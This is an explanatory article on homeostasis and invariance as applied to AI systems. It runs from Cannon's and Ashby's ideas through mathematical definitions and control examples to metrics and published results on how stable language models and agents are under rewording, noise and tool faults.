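# Homeostasis and invariance in AI systems: keeping behaviour stable under perturbation

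## What homeostasis and invariance mean for an AI system

Homeostasis means keeping a chosen quantity within a range despite disturbances, usually by detecting and correcting deviations. Invariance means that a specified behaviour stays the same under a specified set of changes. The terms come from physiology and mathematics respectively, but both describe properties that people want in AI systems. For example, a chatbot that states the right dose of a drug should state the same dose when the question contains a typing error (invariance), and a chatbot that slides into an odd persona during a long conversation should return to its usual one (homeostasis). The typing error and the long conversation are both perturbations, which are deliberate or accidental changes to a system's input, internal state, weights or surroundings.

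Stability can also be a fault, as when a chatbot still gives the adult dose even though the patient is a child. Anyone who wants a stable system therefore has to specify what should stay the same, and under which changes. Physiologists and engineers had to answer both questions long before chatbots existed.

### Cannon's steady states

The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis in 1926, building on Claude Bernard's argument that birds and mammals can live independently of the weather because their internal fluids stay nearly constant. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, stress that Cannon took his prefix from the Greek for "similar", not "same". He gave ranges rather than exact values. Human body temperature normally varies between 36.3°C and 37.3°C over a day, and blood glucose between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. When glucose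 rises above 130, some of it moves into connective tissue, and the liver and muscles store some as glycogen. When it drops below 70, glycogen is converted back into glucose. Serious symptoms start only at around 45, so Cannon called the range from 45 to 70 a margin of safety.

Textbooks now usually describe homeostasis more narrowly, as negative feedback. A sensor compares the quantity with a set point, the value to maintain, and a mechanism works to reduce the difference, as in a thermostat. Bechtel and Bich blame this narrowing on the cyberneticists, who in the 1940s tried to build one science of control for animals and machines. In Cannon's account of glucose, nothing in the body has to compare a measurement with a target; the chemistry reverses when the concentration falls. Where something like a set point does exist, it can change, as the set point for body temperature does when a person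 has a fever or a mammal hibernates, rising in the first case and falling in the second.

An AI model can return to its usual behaviour without containing a component that stores what that behaviour is. Like other regulating systems, an AI agent whose goal is to keep some quantity within a range can maintain a bad set point as firmly as a good one.

### Ashby's homeostat

In March 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished a machine called the homeostat. *The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016) describes it as bulky, somewhat baroque, made from military surplus and built only to regain stability after a disturbance. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. As a magnet swung, it moved a wire through a trough of water with a voltage across it, so that the unit put out a current proportional to the magnet's angle from the centre. Each unit's current pushed on the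 magnets of the other three, so a nudge to one magnet disturbed all four.

Ashby's homeostat sensed the angles of its four magnets and responded in two ways. The first was through the currents between its units. Depending on how the units were connected, these currents either returned a displaced magnet to the centre or drove the magnets away from it with increasing speed. The second response began when a magnet reached about 45 degrees. A relay closed, and a stepping switch began to move through 25 positions, each of which changed the strength and sign of the currents entering that unit. Ashby had taken the settings from a table of random numbers, and the four switches together gave 390,625 combinations. A switch kept stepping while its magnet stayed far out and stopped when the magnet came back. The homeostat counted as stable once all four magnets rested at the centre and returned there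 after a push.

Ashby tested this with a single unit that fed back into itself. When he reversed the connection by hand, the first new switch position restored stability. When he reversed it again, three positions failed before the fourth worked. He called the property ultrastability and compared it to an automatic pilot. An ordinary autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round would keep increasing the plane's roll, but an ultrastable one would do so only until the deviation forced a change in its own wiring.

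In another test Ashby joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he designed the machine. The homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he took the fibre away, the machine became unstable again, because its stability had depended on its surroundings as well as its own settings.

### Three mathematical definitions

Modern mathematicians have made the idea exact. Antoneli, Golubitsky and colleagues (2024), in *Homeostasis in Input-Output Networks*, start with a system that settles into a stable state for each fixed value of an outside input I. They pick one quantity to watch and write z(I) for its settled value. Three definitions follow:

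- Near-perfect homeostasis: z stays within a margin δ of its value at a reference input I₀, so that |z(I) − z(I₀)| ≤ δ for every I in some interval.
- Infinitesimal homeostasis: the derivative dz/dI is zero at one point I₀, so that z is momentarily flat there.
- Perfect homeostasis: the derivative is zero throughout the interval, so that z is constant.

Perfect homeostasis implies infinitesimal homeostasis, which in turn implies near-perfect homeostasis close to I₀. Neither converse holds. Near-perfect homeostasis is a weak condition when the margin δ is large, because almost any output then satisfies it.

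The interval matters just as much. In one model of the kidney that Antoneli and colleagues cite, blood flow through a small artery hardly changes while the pressure is between 90 and 190 millimetres of mercury. Below 90 it falls quickly, and above 190 it rises substantially. Tests at only 120 and 150 would show excellent regulation but wouldn't reveal either limit.

Antoneli and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of homeostasis: recovering from a single, brief disturbance, and holding a quantity steady despite a permanent change in outside conditions. They consider the second meaning stronger and more appropriate, and their definitions capture it.

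### A worked example

Suppose a quantity x has a target of 10 and equals I + u, where I is the disturbance and u is the correction a controller applies. With no controller, u is zero and x = I, so x doubles if I rises from 10 to 20.

Proportional feedback makes the correction a fixed multiple of the current error. With a gain of 9, u = −9(x − 10). Substituting gives x = I − 9x + 90, so 10x = I + 90 and x = (I + 90)/10. When I rises from 10 to 20, x rises only from 10 to 11. Boyd's Stanford lecture *Integral action* gives the general rule that, for a constant disturbance, proportional feedback divides the error by one plus the gain. Some error always remains, because zero error would produce zero correction. Here, x has to be off target by 1 to produce the correction of −9.

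Integral feedback bases the correction on the running sum of past errors. The sum keeps changing until the error is zero, so x can settle only at 10. Suppose that at each step the controller subtracts half the current error from u. After A jumps to 20, x goes 20, 15, 12.5, 11.25 and on towards 10, while u settles at −10. Boyd warns that too little integral gain makes the recovery slow and too much makes the system oscillate or become unstable. In this example, if the controller subtracts two and a half times the error at each step, x goes 20, −5, 32.5, and never settles.

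| Control | Settled x at I = 10 | Settled x at I = 20 | Slope dx/dI | Homeostasis from I = 10 to I = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 1 | Near-perfect only with a margin of 10 |
| Proportional, gain 9 | 10 | 11 | 1/10 | Near-perfect with a margin of 1 |
| Integral | 10 | 10 | 0 | Perfect |

Proportional control never gives infinitesimal homeostasis here, because the slope is one tenth everywhere. *Homeostatic Mechanisms in Biological Systems* (Cardoso de Andrade, Madeira and Antoneli, 2022) discusses a similar case in biology, chemical chains whose product slows its own production. Under the usual assumptions, their response can be nearly flat but never exactly flat. Infinitesimal homeostasis requires a curve such as x = 10 + (I − 15)³/125, which is flat at I = 15. On this curve, x stays between 9 and 11 as I goes from 10 to 20, but reaches 18 at I = 25.

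The table lists only settled values, so it doesn't show that x was at 20 before the integral controller brought it back to 10. Ashby explained in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) why such errors are hard to avoid. A thermostat in a water bath can't respond to a cold flask until the temperature starts to drop, and the better it holds the temperature, the less information it receives. Regulation by error therefore needs small errors to prevent large ones. Small errors are acceptable in a water bath, but an AI system's first error might be a large one, such as deleting a database.

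The alternative is feedforward, which measures the disturbance itself and acts before it does harm. In the example, a controller that can measure I sets u = 10 − I, and x never moves. *The Structure of Infinitesimal Homeostasis in Input-Output Networks* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that the mechanisms of infinitesimal homeostasis in the networks it studies fall into just two classes, generalised versions of feedback and feedforward.

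### Why a constant result needs varied responses

Whatever the mechanism, the correction u has to change to keep x constant. Ashby turned this into a theorem using a game. A disturbance determines the row of a table, the regulator selects a column based on that row, and the cell where they meet is the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
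| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can get outcome a every time by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If it always gives the same response, all three outcomes occur. In general, if no outcome appears twice in a column, r possible disturbances and c possible responses leave at least r/c different outcomes, so nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three. If variety is measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

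The condition about columns restricts the law to disturbances that would all make a difference if the regulator did nothing. Some protection works by preventing disturbances from making a difference. Ashby's example is the tortoise's shell, which reduces all kinds of blows and bites to almost nothing without any response from the tortoise. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on the Principia Cybernetica website, calls this buffering and subtracts it separately in the formula. At the other extreme, Ashby put the fencer, who wears no armour but can also avoid injury by watching the opponent closely and parrying each thrust differently.

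### Invariance

Behaviour is invariant if it stays the same when the input is perturbed, whatever mechanism produces it. Let f(x) be the behaviour of interest on input x, and let T be a stated set of perturbations, each of which turns one input into another. Then f is invariant under T if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T and every input x under consideration.

Whether a system counts as invariant depends on the choice of f and T. A chatbot rarely produces the same wording twice, so f is usually something coarser than the text of the reply, such as which of four options it picks or whether it refuses. The choice of T matters because a model that ignores typing errors may still change its answer when the user flatters it. A system can also be invariant but useless. For example, a chatbot that met every request with the same refusal would be invariant under any perturbation. Wang and colleagues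 note that the output is constant if no path leads to it from the input, and they set this case aside as uninteresting.

If the equation holds for all inputs, it also holds for chains of perturbations, since f(s(t(x))) = f(t(x)) = f(x). Enough single-word swaps, each of which may look harmless, will turn a question about an adult's dose into one about a child's. A system strictly invariant to every such swap would have to give both questions the same answer. This failure to respond to a change that should alter the answer is called excessive invariance.

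Perfect homeostasis is the special case of invariance in which f is the settled value of the regulated quantity and T contains all changes of I within the interval. Ashby advised buyers to choose the water bath whose temperature record gives no clue to what disturbed it, which fits both ideas. But only the regulated quantity is invariant. A body holds its temperature by sweating, shivering and redirecting its blood, so if f were the rate of sweating, there would be no invariance. Ashby made the same point with a searchlight that follows an aircraft. Its angle to the ground swings widely while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero.

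Varied behaviour in a test is not necessarily a sign of instability. If a user insists, with one bad argument after another, that seven times eight is 54, a good tutor keeps the answer at 56 and changes the explanation each time. Whether the tutor counts as invariant depends on whether the test measures its answer or its wording.

### Where a language model keeps its state

A language model is a program that continues text. Software splits the input text, called the prompt, into tokens (words or pieces of words). A neural network turns the tokens into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes in the process are its activations. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. The layers' computations depend on the weights, often billions of numbers that are learned in training and do not change in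 ordinary use. The network then outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, often partly at random, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text until the reply is complete.

Every token the model produces becomes part of its next input. This loop allows a kind of feedback, because the model can write down a wrong step, process that step as text, and correct it. The loop ends with the call (one prompt and its reply). If the model's weights are fixed, an error signal can reach the next call only through text or outside memory. Chat software supplies the text by resending the whole conversation with each new message. An agent, a model that acts through tools, may keep notes in a file, and a separate program may monitor the replies and adjust the prompt.

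The homeostat's switches stayed where they had stopped, so the machine retained the result of its past errors. Integral control likewise needs somewhere to keep its running sum. A bare model has no such place, so any steadiness it shows from one separate call to the next has to come from its training, and in that respect it is closer to the tortoise than to the fencer.

A perturbation can enter at five places, and its effects last for different lengths of time.

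| Place | Examples | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A typing error, a rewording, a user's remark that the answer is surely B | One call, unless the text stays in the conversation |
| Activations | A researcher removes part of the computation, or adds a chosen direction to the residual stream | As long as the intervention runs, and longer through the tokens it has altered |
| Conversation | Fifty turns of role-play, or a user in growing distress | Until the conversation ends or the software drops the earlier turns |
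| Weights | Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model; rounding the weights to save memory | Every later call |
| Environment | A tool that fails, a file that has moved, a web page with hidden instructions | Until the surroundings change back |

The places overlap, since a web page affects a language model only once its text has entered the prompt. But the last column affects what counts as recovery. A stray remark in a single prompt is like a push on one of Ashby's magnets, and the system has recovered if the next call goes well. Fine-tuning is like reversing the wire, as Ashby did, because it changes the machinery that would have to make the correction. An ordinary model in use has no stepping switch to find a replacement for that machinery.

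## How to measure whether behaviour stays the same

Under a strict reading of f(t(x)) = f(x), a single changed answer makes a chatbot non-invariant, and no useful chatbot is likely to pass. Researchers therefore edit inputs in ways that should make no difference, and measure how often the behaviour changes and by how much. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) credits Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues with formalising these invariance tests for language software, which they introduced in 2020 as part of a testing method named CheckList. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) notes that CheckList's templated edits exposed failures that did not show up on a single test set. Gan and Ng had already found in 2019 that question-answering programs lost substantial accuracy on paraphrased questions.

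### Four choices behind every score

Running an invariance test requires choosing a behaviour, a set of perturbations, a measure of distance between behaviours, and a way to summarise the results.

The behaviour f might be the answer a model gives, whether that answer is right, or the whole series of actions an agent takes. If the right answer is 20 and a model gives 12 for one wording and 15 for another, measuring only whether it is right would miss the change in its answer.

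The perturbations T should not change the correct answer, but this is hard to guarantee. Faghih and colleagues had a language model write paraphrases and discarded those that shared too many words with the original. They then checked the rest with a language-model judge and a second program that tests whether two sentences imply each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs that passed and confirmed 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. For agents, tests can vary the environment as well as the wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rename the fields in a tool's data, change date formats, and make tools fail with a probability of 20%.

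The simplest distance d is 0 if two answers match and 1 if they differ. It misses any change that stops short of flipping the answer, such as a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that measures based on the probabilities themselves detected effects far better than flip rates did. One of them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log(P(k)/Q(k)), summed over the answer options k. It has no upper limit, and swapping P and Q changes its value. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

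JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms, ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If there are two possible outcomes and the probability of one drops from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is about 0.02.

Finally, a tester can report the average over perturbations or the worst case. The average suits an ordinary user, who will use one wording of many. The worst case matters more when someone is searching for a wording that fails. The strongest worst-case result is a certified radius, a proven size of change below which the answer can't flip. A worst case found by testing covers only the perturbations tried, so it depends on their number. Thakur and colleagues tested random samples of their rewordings and, with one per problem, found only 30% of the problems whose correctness flipped under the full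 set. They found 74% with five and 93% with ten.

Worst-case scores also magnify mistakes in the test. Suppose each question has 20 rewordings, and 2% of all rewordings accidentally change the right answer. A model that answers every question correctly as worded will then be marked wrong at least once on about a third of the questions.

### Ten questions, two wordings

Suppose a model gets eight of ten questions right. After the questions are reworded, it again gets eight right, but two answers have gone from right to wrong and two from wrong to right.

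| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ratio | min(accuracy after / accuracy before, 1) | 1.0 |
| Flip rate | (1/N) × number of questions i with f(xᵢ) ≠ f(t(xᵢ)) | 40% |
| Worst-case accuracy | share of questions right on every wording | 60% |
| Best-case accuracy | share of questions right on at least one wording | 100% |
| Best-to-worst spread | best-case minus worst-case accuracy | 40 points |

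Here f is correctness. If f were the answer itself, the flip rate could be higher, because it would also count changes from one wrong answer to another.

The accuracy ratio, which Rabanser and colleagues use to measure robustness, is a perfect 1.0 here because the gains and losses cancel. Capping the ratio at 1 can also hide changes, since a model that went from five right answers to eight would score 1.0 too. Thakur and colleagues count gains and losses separately. Their best-case accuracy is the ordinary score plus the share of questions gained (here 80% + 20% = 100%), and their worst-case accuracy is the ordinary score minus the share lost.

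Yang and colleagues also consider the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no results. If p₁₁ is the share of questions right both times, p₀₀ the share wrong both times, p₁₀ the share right only before the rewording, and p₀₁ the share right only after it, then phi is (p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁) divided by the square root of the product of four shares (right before, wrong before, right after, wrong after). In the example, phi is −0.25 because after the rewording the model correctly answered only six of the eight questions it had first got right, but both of the questions it had first got wrong.

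Such cancellation happens in practice. Faghih and colleagues graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compared each model's grade on the original wording with its most common grade across all wordings. In one case the two methods gave the same overall accuracy but different grades on 23% of the questions.

With several wordings per question, a tester can also measure how much the answers agree with each other. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses the share of answers that match the most common one. If five paraphrases get the answers B, B, B, C and A, that share is 3/5, or 0.6, whether or not B is right. Faghih and colleagues' non-determinism rate instead counts every question that receives at least two different grades. The question in this example would count if A, B or C is right, but not if all three are wrong, because every answer would then be graded incorrect.

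### Repeated runs of an agent

An agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with outcome consistency. They run each task several times, write p for the share of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1, which is p(1 − p) and can't exceed ¼. Dividing the variance by ¼ and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

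If three tasks succeed in 5, 4 and 0 of 5 runs, their success rates p are 1, 0.8 and 0. Their consistency scores are 1, 0.36 and 1, because a task that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. Outcome consistency is the mean of these scores, 0.79.

Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to separate consistency from ability. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks scores 1, and its owner can give the remaining tasks to someone else. If the agent instead has a 60% chance on every task, its true score is 0.04, and the owner can't tell in advance which tasks to check. With few runs per task, the measured score tends to be too high. Over five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero.

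Two successful runs can also take different routes. To compare them, Rabanser and colleagues use two forms of trajectory consistency:

- By action type: 1 minus the average JSD between pairs of runs, where each run's distribution is the share of its actions that are searches, edits and so on.
- By order: 1 minus the average edit distance between pairs of runs. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one action sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

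Suppose an agent searches, reads, edits and tests on one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests on the next. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so consistency by type is 1. Two substitutions out of four actions turn one sequence into the other, so consistency by order is 0.5. If one run were half reading and half editing and the other were all reading, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) would be 0.31, so consistency by type would be 0.69.

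Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, add weights so that differences later in a run count for more. They argue that varied exploration at the start may be harmless, but an agent that still varies at the end is unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues also score the consistency of resource use. For each resource, such as time or money, they divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average the results and take e to the power of minus that average.

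Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the overall score when flexibility is valuable, for example when an agent has to work around a broken tool. Trajectory consistency matters more when an auditor has to check what the agent did.

### The noise floor

Any of these scores can mislead if the behaviour would have varied even without the perturbation. The noise floor is how much behaviour varies when someone runs the same input again. Some of this variation is intentional, because a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply, but often it doesn't.

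Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics chip, gave exactly the same result every time. This counts against a common theory that the order of additions varies because the chip's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order.

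The same prompt can produce different replies depending on how many other people are using the server. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums, which can slightly change the activations. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can decide between them, and the replies diverge from there.

The lab sent one large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

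The remedy is batch-invariant computation, in which the chip adds up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. The hardest step to fix is attention, where a transformer combines information from earlier tokens. Chips often split this work into more or fewer pieces depending on their load. The lab fixed the size of the pieces, so that 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work.

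Batch invariance only prevents other users' traffic from changing a model's reply. With it, when two tokens are almost equally likely, the software picks the same one every time for the same prompt, but moving a comma in the prompt can still make it pick the other.

Setting the temperature to zero isn't enough to remove the noise. Thakur and colleagues tested each wording only once, at temperature zero, so they can't tell how many answers would have flipped without any rewording. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* attributes any variation left at temperature zero to the model, though some of it may come from the server.

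### Is the change larger than the noise?

To find out whether changing a prompt changes a model's behaviour, evaluators also need to rerun the original prompt and compare the variation between reruns with the variation between prompts on the same scale. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that required a correct call to a software tool. Over ten runs at temperature zero, the models switched between right and wrong on only one, three and four tasks respectively. Trivial changes to the prompts, such as removing extra spaces or adding a reminder to use the tools, hardly affected average accuracy, but the models passed a somewhat different set of tasks each time.

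Chen and colleagues report that the variation between wordings was 11 to 58 times as large as the variation between reruns. That comparison is misleading because it sets the spread of individual tasks against the spread of averages over 150 tasks, and averages vary much less. A fairer comparison is the share of tasks on which two runs disagree, which can be estimated from their data. If that share is q, the standard deviation of the differences between the runs is about √q. For Llama 3.1 8B, the typical standard deviation between wordings was 16 percentage points, so two wordings disagreed on about 3% of tasks. The reported correlations imply that reruns of the same prompt disagreed on about 0.1%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures are roughly 3% and 1%. For Llama 3.3 70B, both are about 1%, so rewording had no visible effect beyond the variation between reruns.

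Reruns can show that an edit changed a model's behaviour, but not which part of the edit caused the change. Yang and colleagues found that a model changed its answer on 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and on 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The first figure on its own could be mistaken for evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a neutral one that alters a similar share of the tokens. When they applied this method to an earlier medical study, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. The method can still detect bias, as it did when a model had to guess people's occupations from their biographies.

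A neutral edit is a good baseline for measuring how gender affects a model's answers, but not for measuring stability, because changes after a neutral edit are themselves a sign of instability. A model that changes 14% of its medical answers after a harmless paraphrase is unstable, whether or not gender also affects its answers.

### Statistical tests

Yang and colleagues test whether the gap between the effects of targeted and neutral edits could be chance. For each question, they measure how far each edit moved the model's answer probabilities and subtract the neutral edit's effect from the targeted edit's. They then use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is reliably above zero. A flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so they use a bootstrap for it instead. They redraw the questions at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and count how often the gap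 disappears.

Neither test measures which way the answers moved. The regression Δy = βd + error does, where Δy is the change in the model's output and d is +1 for an edit in one direction and −1 for the opposite edit. Random flips tend to cancel out in β, so it can pick up a small but consistent shift.

Free text needs another approach, because two replies can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying Perturbation Impacts for Large Language Models*, proceed as follows:

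1. Sample several replies to the original prompt and several to the perturbed one.
2. Measure how similar the original replies are to each other, which gives the noise floor.
3. Measure how similar the original replies are to the perturbed ones, and compare the two sets of similarities.
4. Shuffle the labels many times and recalculate. If few shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

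*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) pairs a p-value with an effect size, which measures how far the replies have shifted. Both are needed because, with enough samples, even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant. The method depends on a similarity measure that matches human judgements of meaning.

Raj and colleagues build their test on a U-statistic, which here is the average similarity over all pairs of outputs:

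U = (sum of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs i < j) / (number of pairs)

The function k is 1 for equivalent outputs and lower for others. If k is 1 for exact matches and 0 otherwise, and four runs answer B, B, B and C, then three of the six pairs agree and U, the average of k over all pairs, is 0.5. Raj and colleagues average U over many tasks and test the hypothesis that the true average is exactly 1. This hypothesis is too strict to be useful because no pair can score above 1, so a single disagreement refutes it without a statistical test.

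Their test for trajectories is more informative because it accounts for the noise floor. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is the average similarity among the original runs, plus the average similarity among the perturbed runs, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If the perturbation makes no difference, the result is close to zero even when an agent's runs vary a lot.

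Failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove invariance, because the sample may be too small. Even zero flips in 150 questions is compatible with a true flip rate of 2%. To claim stability, a tester should set an acceptable margin in advance, like the δ of near-perfect homeostasis, and collect enough data to show that the flip rate is below it.

### Measuring the computation as well as the answer

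An answer can stay the same while the computation behind it changes. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measure this by hiding words. They take the model's score v for the right answer (the logarithm of its odds) and recalculate it with different combinations of words masked. For two words a and b, the interaction is

I = v(both) − v(a only) − v(b only) + v(neither)

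The interaction between two words is their combined effect beyond what each contributes alone. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. For a larger set S, the formula adds and subtracts the scores v(S′) of all its subsets S′, with signs that alternate by subset size: I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|S′|) v(S′), summed over every subset S′ of S.

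Qin and colleagues then make a small change to the surrounding template, such as writing "Answers" in capitals, and measure how the interactions change. Their metric, interaction-based prompt sensitivity, averages |I − I′| / (½(|I| + |I′|)) over the interactions that are large under either template. A change from 0.62 to 0.61 adds almost nothing, while any interaction that changes sign scores the maximum of 2. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the large interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

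It's unclear how worrying that is. The largest 3% to 5% of interactions come close to reproducing the model's score, which is better evidence that the network computes in these units than the exact match from all of them, since the interactions of any function add up to its output by construction. But changes inside a system can also keep its output steady, as sweating does for body temperature. Unstable interactions would count as hidden fragility only if they predicted which answers flip under the next perturbation. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the number of masked inputs doubles with every extra word.

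### The companion test

A program that answers every question with "500 milligrams" has a flip rate of zero and an outcome consistency of 1. To catch such excessive invariance, a tester also needs to make edits that change the right answer and check that the model switches to the new one. CheckList already included similar tests, in which the output should move in a known direction.

Many invariance tests produce suitable material and throw it away. Thakur and colleagues' checking model accepts a rewording of "30 minutes" as "half an hour" but rejects "8 days" as "72 hours", because 8 days is 192 hours. With the new answer worked out, the rejected edit becomes a companion test. Here are invented results for two programs that give drug doses, each facing ten harmless edits, such as typing errors, and ten that turn the adult patient into a child:

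| Program | Right after a harmless edit | Right after the patient becomes a child |
|---|---|---|
| Always prints the adult dose | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Uses the patient's age, but typing errors sometimes affect its answer | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The first program scores higher if we measure only invariance. The edits in the two columns should also be about the same size. If the harmless edits change a single letter and the edits that should change the answer rewrite a whole sentence, a model could score well by changing its answer whenever much of the text has changed, without using the patient's age.

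## How stable current models are when wording, framing and tools change

An agent calls tools, reads the results and acts on them over many steps, so it can be unstable in more ways than a chatbot that answers single questions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models as agents, all released by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026.

The study tested the agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions call for web browsing, reading files or running code, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference answer. The study used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the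 other 26. The errors had made agents look much worse than they were. On the *Provider* page of Princeton's online dashboard for the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26.

Rabanser and colleagues planned five runs of every task, at temperature zero where the model allows that setting. They then made three kinds of change:

- Rewording: GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
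- Changed formats: a tool's field flight_number became flightNumber, or 14:00 became 2:00 PM.
- Tool faults: each tool call had a 20% chance of meeting a fault, usually a timeout, a server error or a rate limit.

The table shows GAIA results for seven of the models, from the *Benchmark* and *Agent* pages of Princeton's dashboard. The last three columns are accuracy ratios, so 1.00 means no loss.

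| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tool faults | Changed formats | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
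| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rewording score of 0.86 means its accuracy fell from 76% to about 66% when the questions looked hastily typed.

### Tool faults and rewording

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents handle technical failures well but remain vulnerable to superficial changes in wording, a pattern they call counterintuitive. Across all 15 models on GAIA, the median score is 1.00 for tool faults and 0.82 for rewording. GPT-5.2 is the only clear exception, losing more accuracy to faults than to rewording.

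The fault test was milder than it sounds, however. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, one call in five meets a fault, but the test software retries the call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. An agent making ten tool calls would have about an 80% chance of seeing no error.

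The rewording test, however, may have been too harsh. GPT-4o was told to keep every piece of information when rewording, but Rabanser and colleagues describe filtering out only formatting debris and very short outputs. If one rewording in twenty lost a necessary detail, a perfectly steady agent would score about 0.95. This is a real risk, because Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, had to discard 21% of 5,673 machine-written test items after a series of validity checks.

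Lost details are unlikely to explain a median of 0.82, so rewording probably makes these agents less accurate. But the study doesn't show that they handle broken tools better than odd phrasing. The agents would have to encounter far more of the faults to establish that.

### Are larger models less consistent?

The paper specifies five runs per task for τ-bench, but the dashboard's accuracies for the 26 tasks fit only three. For example, 79.5%, 60.3% and 20.5% are 62, 47 and 16 successes out of 78, and no whole number out of 130 gives any of them. With three runs, a task's outcome consistency is 1 if all the runs agree and 1/9 if they don't, so the number of tasks with mixed results can be calculated from a model's overall score. GPT-5.5's score in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* is 0.829, which means five tasks had mixed results. The same calculation works for Princeton's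 *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Google's models.

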